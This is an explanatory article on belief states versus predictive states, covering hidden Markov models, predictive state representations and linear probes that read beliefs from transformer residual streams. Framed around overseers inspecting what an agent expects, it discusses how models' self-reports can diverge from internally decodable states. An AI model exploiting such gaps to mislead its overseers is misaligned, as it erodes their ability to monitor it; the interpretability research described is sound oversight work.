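# Belief states and predictive states in language models, and reading off what a model expects

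## What are belief states and predictive states?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) that could come next. Software generates text by drawing one of those tokens, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. To predict well, such a system has to keep some summary of what came before, and belief states and predictive states are the two standard ways to describe that summary. A belief state is a set of probabilities for the hidden conditions that the source of the text might be in. A predictive state is a set of probabilities for what might come next, over stretches longer than a single token. Both ideas are older than the transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models.

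The people who build and oversee these models have a practical reason to care: they would like to know what a model expects when it is about to write or act. Take a model that works as a software agent and is about to run a command that clears out a directory. Does it expect the program to work afterwards? Does it expect to lose the user's files? Its next-token probabilities are open to inspection, but they cover one token, so they may show how the command will begin and nothing about what follows. One can put the question to the model, and get an answer that has little to do with whatever produces the command. One can also let the command run and see, which is a bad way to find out about deleted files. That leaves looking inside the network. (Nothing in the word "expects" needs to imply experience. A model expects an event if the state of its computation fixes a high probability for that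 event.)

The model's only input is its history, which consists of the tokens in its context and, for an agent, its past actions and their results. A complete copy of the history would be enough for prediction but would explain very little, much as a novice can't tell who is winning from a list of chess moves. It is more interesting to study what the network has computed from the history.

In a transformer, that work takes place in the residual stream. At each token position the network carries a long list of numbers, a vector, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Attention components bring in information from earlier positions, and other components transform what is already there. After the last layer the network converts the vector into next-token probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from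 the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the residual stream as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. So if a model has formed an expectation that it has not yet put into words, these vectors are the place to look. (All of them, strictly: later computation can reach back to earlier positions, so the newest vector need not hold everything.)

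The numbers in the vector have no labels, so researchers test whether they carry some quantity by training a probe, a small and usually linear model that learns from labelled examples to predict the quantity from the vector. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, traces it to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from the vectors that represent them. Researchers have since applied the method to much else, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarizes the finding that the residual stream contains information beyond the next-token prediction.

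But training a probe requires a correct label for every training example. Parts of speech are easy enough to label. To label what a model expects, we first have to decide what an expectation is.

### The Zero-One-Random process

Belief states and predictive states are easier to explain with a source of text whose rules are fully known, such as a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves at random between states nobody observes and emits a visible token at each step. Its current state alone determines the probabilities of which token it emits and which state it moves to next. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a very small HMM as an illustration, the Zero-One-Random process. It repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its output might read 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1.

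The process has three hidden states. It emits the fixed 0 from S0, the fixed 1 from S1, and the random bit from SR. An observer sees only the bits, not whether each one is fixed or random.

An observer who knows these rules but starts watching midway has no reason, before seeing a bit, to favour any of the three points in the cycle. If the first bit they see is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came out as 1. The fixed 1 is more likely, because the random bit is a 1 only half the time. So the process is now probably in SR, possibly in S0, and certainly not in S1.

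If another 1 follows, the observer knows its place in the sequence. A random 1 is always followed by a 0, so the earlier 1 must have been the fixed one, the later 1 was the random bit, and the next bit must be 0. From then on the observer always knows its place, whatever the random bits are. If a 0 follows instead, two possibilities remain: a fixed 1 and then a random 0, or a random 1 and then the fixed 0. The observer has to wait for one more bit to tell which is right.

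An observer's next-token prediction, here the odds on the next bit, is a poor guide to how much the observer knows. Shai and colleagues point out that an observer who has seen nothing, one who has seen 1 then 0, and one who has seen 0 then 1 should all give even odds on the next bit. The observer who saw 0 then 1 knows exactly where the process is, since only the fixed pair fits, and gives even odds because the random bit comes next. The other two give even odds because they don't know where it is.

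### Two descriptions of the same knowledge

An observer's belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the history that observer has seen. For the Zero-One-Random process, it consists of three probabilities, for S0, S1 and SR. The observer who saw 0 then 1 assigns all the probability to SR. The one who saw 1 then 0 divides it between S0 and S1, and the one who has seen nothing spreads it evenly over all three states. After each new bit, the observer updates the distribution by the ordinary rules of probability.

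The other way is to give the probability of each possible future. This description refers only to future bits, not to hidden states. Suppose we ask whether the next two bits will both be 0. The observer who saw 0 then 1 gives this an even chance, because it happens exactly when the random bit is 0. The observer who saw 1 then 0 can rule it out, because the fixed 1 is one of the next two bits under either interpretation of what they saw. The observer who has seen nothing thinks it possible but unlikely. The three observers therefore answer this question differently, though they would all give the same answer about the next bit alone.

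A test is a specified sequence of future observations, like "0 and then 0". A predictive state consists of the probabilities, given the history, of enough tests to work out the probability of every other test. There are infinitely many tests, but for many processes a handful is enough. The tests in a smallest sufficient set are called core tests.

The idea of a predictive state took its present form in research on systems that respond to actions. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) contrasts it with two older approaches. One assumes the system has hidden states and estimates which one it is in. The other uses recent history directly, such as the last few observations, and so loses anything that happened earlier. A predictive state represents what will happen instead of recording past observations.

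For an agent, Littman and colleagues treat a test as an experiment that specifies both actions and observations. The test's probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent took those actions. For the agent with the directory, a test might be to run the clean-up command, start the program, and see it start without an error. This test has a probability even if the agent never runs the command, which makes tests attractive to anyone who wants to know an action's expected consequences before the agent takes it.

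### What each description asks of an investigator

An observer who knows the rules of the Zero-One-Random process can calculate the belief state from the predictive state, and vice versa. The general conditions for this are a matter of linear algebra. But reading a belief state out of a trained network has very different requirements from reading out a predictive state.

A belief state requires a list of hidden states, which the data do not supply. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, call such states "nominal". Suppose the process in the running example tosses its coin one step early. Two states replace SR, one that emits a 0 and one that emits a 1, and the process picks between them as it leaves S1. The output has exactly the same statistics as before, so the probability of every test is unchanged. But an observer who has seen 0 then 1, and who assigned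 all probability to SR in the three-state version, now splits it evenly between the two new states. Whether this observer counts as certain about the hidden state therefore depends on which HMM is used to describe the process.

Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many HMMs generate any given process. With a toy process, the investigator can at least use the HMM that produced the data. In principle, an HMM with enough states, perhaps infinitely many, could also generate ordinary text, but nobody has a list of its states or knows whether the list should include the author's mood, the topic, the genre or something without a name.

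Predictive states avoid the problem because they refer only to observable events. An investigator can define a test without any theory of what lies behind the text, then compare the predicted probability with what follows. However, someone has to choose the tests, and the results give only indirect information about hidden states, such as whether the user is joking. A belief state over "joking" and "serious" would directly give the probability that the model assigns to each. With a predictive state, the reader would have to infer this from the probabilities of various replies.

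Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the history that is sufficient for predicting the future. This definition does not mention hidden states, so it is much closer to that of a predictive state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses "belief geometry" for an arrangement of vectors in which nearby vectors must give similar predictions about the future. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), on models of text-based environments, draws the distinction more clearly. Its learned state only has to distinguish histories that lead to different observable outcomes, so two transcripts with quite different wording can share a state. It does not have to recover the environment's hidden state.

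In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue that, for agents, we need to settle what the state describes before choosing between belief and predictive states. It could describe the environment (what the program would do if the agent ran a given command), the agent (which command it would issue if it saw a given output), or the two together (the transcript that will actually unfold). They show that a summary sufficient for one of these may not be sufficient for another. For example, an agent that never deletes anything can predict its own transcripts well without keeping track of what a deletion would do.

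### Decodable, used, reported

Suppose a network has learned to predict the Zero-One-Random process, and a probe on its residual stream outputs "SR" whenever a well-informed observer would be sure the process is in state SR. The conclusion that the network believes the process is in SR combines three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that it can be extracted from the activations. This is all that a successful probe shows, and Barez and colleagues list reasons for caution even about that. The probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the target. If it is powerful enough, it may be computing the target itself. In this example, a few consecutive bits usually reveal the place in the cycle, so a powerful probe could work out the state from a plain record of recent bits, even if the network had never done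 so. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can do little computation of their own.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. A vector may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes potential use from actual use. It adds that actual use may not show in behaviour. For example, one can regard an item held in working memory as used by the working-memory system even if the person never acts on it. Showing actual use requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. In the example, one would overwrite the part of the vector that the probe reads so that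 it indicates S0. If the network uses this part, its prediction should change from even odds to a 0 with near certainty.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Claims that a network uses the information it holds also often go untested. For example, Shai and colleagues read belief states out of small transformers, but say they did not directly test whether the networks use them to update on new tokens.

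The remaining claim is that the model can report the information. A network trained only on bits has no words for it, so the issue arises only with models trained on language, where it comes up constantly because asking a model is much easier than probing it. Besides accuracy, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires grounding, which means that changing the internal state would change the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes reports that the model could have inferred by reading its own earlier output. For example, an agent that has just written "this should be safe" and then, when asked, says it expects no trouble may only be inferring this from its transcript.

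A model's report can also be wrong when its internal information is right. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a model's judgement as two lenses in series. The first encodes the text in an internal representation, and the second turns that representation into an answer. A fault in either gives a wrong answer, and the answer alone does not show which one is at fault. A model can also fail to report a state that is decodable and affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an artificially induced state that a probe could read and that changed what models did, but the models almost never named it when asked.

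Barez and colleagues therefore treat self-reports as a source of hypotheses, but not as sufficient evidence that something is absent. If the agent with the directory says it does not expect to lose any files, its answer gives researchers a reason to look for the opposite expectation in its activations, but is not yet evidence that they will fail to find it.

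## When do the two descriptions say the same thing?

For the Zero-One-Random process, an observer can convert a belief state into a predictive state and back. A little linear algebra shows why this is possible and which processes allow it.

### Updating a belief

Write the belief as a row of three numbers in the order (S0, S1, SR). An HMM has one matrix T(x) for each token x. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the process, when in state s, emits x and moves to s′. Shai and colleagues give these matrices for the Zero-One-Random process:

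| From | T(0): to S0, S1, SR | T(1): to S0, S1, SR |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| S1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| SR | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

When the observer sees x, the belief b changes to

b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up the entries of a row. The numerator takes each state's current probability, multiplies it by the chance of emitting x from that state, and assigns the result to the state the process moves to. The sum of these results is the probability the observer gave to x beforehand. Dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1.

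With no history, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first bit is a 1, bT(1) is (1/6, 0, 1/3). The 1/6 comes from SR, which emits a 1 half the time and leads to S0, and the 1/3 comes from S1, which leads to SR. The entries add up to 1/2, and dividing by that sum gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, the same rule gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). An observer who instead sees 0 and then 1 moves to (1/3, 2/3, 0) and then to (0, 0, 1), and is then certain that the state is SR.

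Only seven beliefs can arise here, four uncertain and three certain, which is unusually few. Shai and colleagues also study a process with three hidden states and infinitely many possible beliefs.

### A table of histories and tests

To describe the same process without hidden states, Singh and colleagues use a table they call the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every history and a column for every test, and each entry is the probability of the test given the history. The table is infinite in both directions. Here is a corner of it for the running example, with the beliefs added on the left for comparison (they are not part of the matrix):

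| History | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues regard this matrix as the system itself rather than a model of it, because it involves no assumptions about what produces the tokens. Its top row determines all the others. The probability of a test t after a history h is P(ht) / P(h), and both of these are in the top row because they are probabilities of tests run from the beginning. For example, the chance of a 0 after a 1 is P(10) / P(1), or 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is the 2/3 in the third row.

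The column for 00 separates the three observers who give even odds on the next bit (no history, 10 and 01).

In fact, two columns are enough to recover the whole belief. Let p be the probability of the test 0 and r the probability of the test 00. Two 0s in a row can occur only if the process is in SR now and the random bit comes out as 0, because the fixed 0 comes next. So r is half the probability of SR. The next bit is 0 if the process is in S0, or if it is in SR and the random bit comes out as 0, so p is the probability of S0 plus r. Therefore:

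- SR = 2r
- S0 = p − r
- S1 = 1 − p − r

With p = 1/2, an r of 1/6 gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), an r of 0 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), and an r of 1/2 gives (0, 0, 1), as it should.

The same two numbers determine every other column. The probability of 10 is (P(1) + P(00))/2, and the probability of 11 is (P(1) − P(00))/2. These formulas hold in every row, including the infinitely many not shown.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others as weighted sums. Here it is three, and the columns for 0, 1 and 00 will do. Singh and colleagues call the rank of the system-dynamics matrix the linear dimension of the system. The tests in any such smallest set of columns are core tests. The choice is not unique: 0, 00 and 100 would also work. (There are three core tests but only two numbers to remember, p and r, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1.)

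Littman and colleagues gave the formal definition. A set of tests Q forms a predictive state representation, or PSR, if for every test t there is a function f such that

P(t | h) = f(P(Q | h))

for every history h. Here P(Q | h) is the list of probabilities of the tests in Q. The function may differ from test to test but must not depend on the history, since otherwise the history could bring in information that the list lacks. In a linear PSR every f is a weighted sum. The weights can be negative, like the −1/2 that multiplies P(00) in the formula for the test 11.

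Littman and colleagues also proved that an environment with a hidden-state model of n states needs at most n core tests, none longer than n steps. Their proof is a search procedure that builds longer tests by adding a step at the front. For each test, it lists the test's probability from each hidden state. A longer test is added to the set only if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists already there. With n hidden states, at most n lists can be independent, so the search must stop.

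### Updating the predictions directly

A predictive state would be of little use if the observer had to go back to the full history, or to the hidden states, after each token. Neither is necessary. After a new token x, the probability of a test t is

P(t | h, x) = P(xt | h) / P(x | h)

where xt is the test "x and then t". This is the definition of conditional probability. Both quantities on the right are probabilities of tests given the old history, so in a linear PSR they are weighted sums of the old core-test probabilities.

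The observer with no history has p = 1/2 and r = 1/6. If the first bit is a 1, the new p is P(10) / P(1), which is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. The new r is P(100) / P(1), which is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Converting these to a belief gives 2/3 for SR, 1/3 for S0 and 0 for S1, which matches the result of the belief update.

In general, after a 0, the new p is r/p and the new r is zero, because three 0s in a row never happen. After a 1, the new p is (1 − p + r) / (2 − 2p) and the new r is (1 − p − r) / (2 − 2p). Someone could use these rules to follow the process indefinitely without knowing about S0, S1 and SR.

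They could not do it with p alone. If the observers who have seen nothing, 10 and 01 each see a 0 next, their probabilities of another 0 become 1/3, 0 and 1 respectively. A summary that holds just enough to predict the next token can therefore be insufficient to predict the one after it.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, prove that if a summary is sufficient for predicting the next observation, and one can always compute the new summary from the old one and the new observation, then it is sufficient for predicting the entire future. This follows because the probability of a long sequence is a product of next-step probabilities, and the updated summary supplies each of them in turn. The result helps explain how training on the next token could produce information about later ones. But it doesn't imply that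 a transformer stores such a summary at each position, since a transformer can attend to earlier tokens whenever it makes a new prediction.

### Adding actions

When an agent's actions affect what happens, the usual hidden-state model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an HMM whose movements and observations also depend on the action taken. The belief update keeps its form, with one matrix for each pair of an action a and an observation o:

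b′ = bT(a,o) / (bT(a,o)**1**)

The predictive update keeps its form too:

P(t | h, a, o) = P(aot | h) / P(ao | h)

Here aot is the test of taking action a, seeing o, and then carrying out t. In *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States*, Hamilton, Fard and Pineau (2013) put a test's actions after a double bar to mark them as interventions. The actions in a history don't need this mark, because the agent has already taken them. So this kind of predictive state predicts how the environment would respond to each action, but not which action the agent will choose, which matters a lot when the agent is a language model.

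Littman and colleagues illustrate tests with actions using a toy environment called float/reset, which has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The "reset" action puts it at the far right. The observation is 1 if the system is reset when it is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. To predict the result of a reset, an observer has to count the floats since the last one. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The probability drops to 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it keeps falling towards 0.2.

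The predictive update is very simple in this environment. Just after a reset, the test "reset, see 1" has probability 1, and the test "float, see 0, reset, see 1" has probability 0.5. A float always gives a 0, so the denominator in the update is 1. If the agent floats, the new probability of "reset, see 1" is therefore the old probability of the longer test, 0.5. The agent now has the right expectation for a reset without performing one, which would have changed the state it was making the prediction from.

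A model that uses only a fixed number of recent steps can't do this, however large that number is. Once a run of floats is longer than the window, the model can't determine the run's exact length.

### Several inventions of one idea

Some of the literature uses other names for predictive states, but the differences are mostly of emphasis. In 1989 the physicists Crutchfield and Young grouped histories that give the same probabilities for all futures, and called the groups causal states. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes how to build these groups in stages. The first stage groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation. Later stages split the groups using the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. In the running example, the first stage puts the empty history, 10 and 01 in the same group, and the second separates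 them. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the final grouping is the simplest one that predicts as well as the full history, and that it is essentially the only one that simple.

Causal states are classes of histories and have no coordinates. *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000) represents states as vectors instead. Like an HMM, an observable operator model (OOM) has a state vector and a matrix for each token, but both may contain negative numbers. Jaeger requires only that the vector's entries add up to 1, that the sum of the matrices preserves this total, and that no sequence gets a negative probability. Singh and colleagues show that, for systems without actions, OOMs of dimension k and linear PSRs with k core tests can describe exactly the same processes.

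Littman and colleagues say they built on Jaeger, whose work mostly left out actions, and on Rivest and Schapire, who used tests with actions but no randomness. Their contribution was to include both actions and randomness. Jaeger did have a version of OOMs for systems with actions, in which the state consists of probabilities for the outcomes of one fixed sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues constructed a small environment that this version cannot represent. The outcomes of one action don't distinguish hidden states 2 and 3, and the outcomes of the other don't distinguish 1 and 3. The environment returns to its starting state right after either action, so a longer experiment doesn't help. A PSR can represent this environment because its core tests can use different actions.

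In his notes, *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), Shalizi counts at least six independent inventions of the idea. The oldest is the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on explanation in the 1960s, and the most mathematically complete is by the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975. Shalizi also mentions that Peter Grassberger disputes Crutchfield and Young's priority, citing a 1986 paper. He cautions against reading too much into the word "causal", because the construction groups naturally occurring histories by what tends to follow them, which does not by itself show what would happen if someone intervened.

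Papers on neural networks now often use the term generalized hidden Markov model (GHMM) for a model very close to Jaeger's. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, define it by a starting vector and one matrix per token. The probability of a sequence is the starting vector multiplied by the matrices of its tokens in order, and then by a fixed column vector, which replaces the column of ones used in an HMM. Multiplying the starting vector by the matrices of a given history, and rescaling the result in the same way as a belief, gives what they call the predictive vector. An HMM is the special case in which all the numbers are ordinary probabilities and the predictive vector is the belief state. They sometimes call the predictive vector a belief state in the general case too, while noting that it always determines a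 distribution over futures but need not be a distribution over hidden states.

### From one probe to the other

The calculation with p and r worked because of a fact that holds for every HMM. For a given test t, let u(t) be the column that lists its probability from each hidden state. Littman and colleagues call this the outcome vector. In the running example, the outcome vector is (1, 0, 1/2) for the test 0 and (0, 0, 1/2) for the test 00. An observer who is unsure of the state should average these numbers using the belief as weights:

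P(t | h) = b(h)u(t)

Test probabilities are therefore a linear function of the belief. Singh and colleagues point out that if the beliefs are the rows of a matrix B and the outcome vectors are the columns of a matrix U, the whole system-dynamics matrix is the product BU. This proves that its rank can't be higher than the number of hidden states.

If a linear probe reads the belief from a network's activations, multiplying its output by u(t) gives a linear probe for any test t, with no further training. Conversely, if a linear probe reads the probabilities of the core tests, and the outcome vectors of those tests form a matrix with an inverse, multiplying the probe's output by that inverse gives a linear probe for the belief. The three formulas for SR, S0 and S1 are this inverse written out.

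An event can also include several sequences. Jaeger notes that one can add up the vectors for all the sequences in an event and use the sum from then on. For example, 00 occurs somewhere in the next three bits if they are 001 or 100 (000 is impossible), and the probability of this is half of 1 − p + r. That is 1/3 for the observer with no history, 1/4 after 10 and 1/2 after 01. For an agent, "the program fails at some point in the next ten steps" is an event of this kind, with far more sequences. Downey, Hefny and Gordon (2017), in *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations*, define a predictive state more generally as the expected values of chosen features of future observations, such as counts or averages. These expected values are also linear in the belief. A conditional probability, such as that of an error given that the next output is a warning, is instead a ratio of two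 linear functions, so one needs to read both and divide.

Jaeger proved that any two smallest OOMs of the same process are related by an invertible linear map, so they hold the same information in different coordinates. One can choose the coordinates so that each entry of the vector is the probability of some future event. If a linear probe reads beliefs from a network's activations, and the map from beliefs to test probabilities has an inverse, then another linear probe can read predictive states just as exactly from the same activations. The first probe's success is therefore no evidence that the network represents hidden states rather than predictions.

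Probes make errors, and converting test probabilities to beliefs can magnify them. The effect is mild in the running example, where SR = 2r, so an error of 0.02 in r becomes an error of 0.04 in the probability of SR. But if the best test for telling two hidden states apart has probability 0.50 from one and 0.51 from the other, an error of 0.01 in reading that test can turn certainty about one state into certainty about the other. Converting beliefs to test probabilities is safer, because it only averages each test's probabilities over the hidden states.

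Requiring linear functions is also a real restriction. A linear PSR for float/reset needs five core tests, as many as there are positions. With nonlinear functions, two tests are enough: "reset, see 1" and "float, see 0, reset, see 1". Their probabilities are always two neighbouring values in the series 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on, so together they identify the place in the series. Singh and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a row of k bits with only the leftmost visible. The agent can rotate the row left or right, or flip the visible bit. Both a POMDP and a linear PSR need 2 to the power k numbers for this system, while a nonlinear PSR needs k + 1. For ten bits, that is 1,024 against 11. A network that stored the 11 numbers would have enough information to predict the system, but a linear probe for the full belief could still fail.

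### When equivalence fails

The belief can sometimes be recovered even when there are more hidden states than core tests. The early-coin version of the running example replaces SR with two coin states, which makes four hidden states, but the output is the same, so the rank is still three. The belief can be recovered here because no history gives any clue about how the coin fell, and the observer therefore always gives the two coin states equal probability, r each.

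The two descriptions are not equivalent when past observations distinguish two hidden states that give the same probabilities for all future observations. Suppose a process first emits an A or a B with equal probability, then produces Zero-One-Random bits from one of two identical sets of hidden states, one used after A and the other after B. An observer who saw the first letter knows which set the process is in. But every test has the same probability from corresponding states in the two sets, so the predictive state doesn't depend on the letter, and no number of tests can recover this part of the belief.

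Two different beliefs can give the same predictions even when all the hidden states have different futures. Suppose an HMM contains SR and both of the early-coin states. All three have different futures, but certainty about SR gives every test the same probability as an even split between the other two. Recovering every possible belief from tests requires the hidden states' futures to be linearly independent, meaning that no state's test probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.

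Riechers and colleagues describe how to remove the redundancy from a GHMM by treating two vectors as the same if they give every future the same probability. This leaves the smallest set of features that predicts as well as possible. Predictions don't get worse, but the reduced description can't show whether the model retains the A, or any other hidden fact that never affects its predictions.

The other failure runs in the opposite direction. Some processes have a small predictive state but no HMM with a finite number of states, so there is no finite list of hidden states to hold beliefs about. Jaeger's example is the "probability clock". It emits two symbols, a and b, and its state is a vector of three numbers. Each a rotates the vector about a fixed axis by one radian, or about 57 degrees, and a b returns it to its starting position. After a run of t a's, Jaeger's matrices give the probability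 of another a as

(3 + sin(t + 1) + cos(t + 1)) / (2(3 + sin t + cos t))

For t from 0 to 7, this probability is 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.37, 0.73, 0.79, 0.60 and 0.44. It keeps rising and falling as long as the a's continue, with a full cycle every 2π (about 6.28) steps.

A finite HMM cannot sustain that pattern. After a long run of a's, its probability of another a has to approach either a constant or a cycle that repeats after a whole number of steps. A cycle of length 2π never does, because 2π is irrational. Jaeger's own proof is geometric. The beliefs of a finite HMM lie in a shape with finitely many corners, and each update has to keep them inside it. A rotation that never returns to its starting angle can only keep vectors inside a round shape. If the angle is an exact fraction of a full turn, an HMM does exist, but it may need very many states. For example, an HMM needs at least a thousand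 states to match a vector of three numbers that turns by one thousandth of a circle at each step.

Riechers and colleagues describe two more processes with no finite HMM, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process. The Bloch Walk comes from repeated measurements of a single quantum bit, while no finite quantum system can generate the Moon process. Both have small GHMMs, which made it possible to check whether networks trained on them learn the predictive vector.

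An HMM's matrices contain only probabilities, so whatever they produce is a valid probability too. OOMs are more general because their matrices can have negative entries, but this removes the guarantee, and it can be hard to tell whether a given OOM is valid. In *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012), the clock's inventor reported that the published example was sound, but that the same recipe with certain other rotation angles gives some sequences negative probabilities, which nobody had noticed for over a decade. He fixed the problem by changing the starting vector. Downey and colleagues report that PSRs learned from data with standard methods can also drift into states that imply negative probabilities, or that grow without limit.

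## What do small transformers trained on known processes represent?

Training rewards a network only for good next-token probabilities, so a trained network may or may not compute anything like a belief about the hidden states of the process that generated its data. To find out, researchers train small networks on simple processes, for which they can calculate the correct belief after every possible history, and then look for those beliefs in the activations.

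### The Mess3 fractal

Shai and colleagues did this first, with a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with its own preferred token (A, B or C). At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the preferred token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

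Before seeing any symbols, an observer gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first state's probability to 0.97, while a B in second place would change the belief to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Unlike in the Zero-One-Random process, the observer never becomes certain of the state, and nearly every history leads to a different belief.

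We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token's update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near that token's corner. Later updates squeeze those copies again, producing a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself at every scale.

A network is unlikely to produce this fractal by accident, so looking for it is a demanding test. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-number residual stream on Mess3 sequences. They ran it on every possible input up to its limit of ten tokens and recorded the final residual stream each time. Then they fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers to the three belief probabilities. The regression identified a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations projected onto that plane formed the predicted fractal.

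A regression with 64 input variables is flexible, so they checked whether it could have produced the fractal even if the network didn't represent beliefs. They shuffled the beliefs among the histories, which kept the fractal as the target but broke the link between each history and its belief. The regression then mapped every history to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the histories and tested it on the other 80%, repeating the split 1,000 times, and the fractal still appeared with a similar error. Finally, they repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved during training. Early copies gave a shapeless cloud, and the fractal became clearer as the network's predictions improved.

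These controls show that training put the information there, but not that the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. In Mess3, the three next-token probabilities completely determine the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would have the same information.

### Beliefs that share a next-token prediction

Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer who knows where the process is in its cycle predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability before the first bit, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. These are three different beliefs with the same next-token prediction. There are 36 possible beliefs in total, including those of observers who are still working out where the process is in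 its cycle.

Histories with the same next-token prediction should have similar activations if the network represents only what it needs for that prediction, but their activations should be as far apart as their beliefs if it represents the belief. For every pair of beliefs, Shai and colleagues compared the distance between the network's representations with the distance between the beliefs and the distance between their next-token predictions. The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between representations (R² = 0.95), and the distances between next-token predictions explained 31%.

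The belief geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers at a position into one vector. It wasn't in the final residual stream or any other single layer. Their explanation is that the last layer only has to supply the next token's probabilities, so distinctions that don't affect those can disappear before the end. This accounts for the final layer but doesn't explain why no earlier layer holds the whole belief. The joined vector also gives the regression several times as many inputs, and the shuffling and held-out controls were for Mess3.

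A network trained to predict the next token has reason to keep distinctions that don't affect its current prediction because, as in the Zero-One-Random process, they may matter for a later one. A recurrent network carries everything forward in a single vector, so this reasoning is enough to prove that an optimal predictor's vector determines the probabilities of all future sequences. For transformers, Shai and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

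Rick Goldstein reportedly built a transformer, choosing each weight by hand, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear geometry, though training produced it in these networks.

### Does a transformer need a state at all?

The hypothesis could fail because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. In RRXOR, it could retrieve the first bit only when it has to predict the third.

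In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) use a small example to prove that a transformer can predict every next token as well as possible without forming a belief state. Suppose the only possible texts are ACA and BCB, and they are equally likely. The second letter is always C, so a network can feed the same vector to its output stage after A as after B and still predict the C perfectly. It can then look back at the first letter to predict the last. The vector after the first letter doesn't contain enough information to work out how the text will end, so it is neither a belief state nor a predictive state.

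This result is about the last vector, from which the network computes its output. Earlier layers still encode the first letter, because the residual stream starts as an encoding of the token. RRXOR looks similar, in that the layers together hold information that the final one lacks. A researcher who probes only the last layer might wrongly conclude that a network represents nothing specific about tokens after the next one.

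Training the network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't solve the problem either, if it predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues' second example has four equally likely texts: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. A first letter of D means that the next two letters match, and an S means that they differ. After either one, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A network that predicts the two positions separately can therefore treat D and S as the same, even though the test "A and then A" has probability 1/2 after D and zero after S. A predictive state has to include the probabilities of whole sequences, which separate forecasts for each position can leave undetermined.

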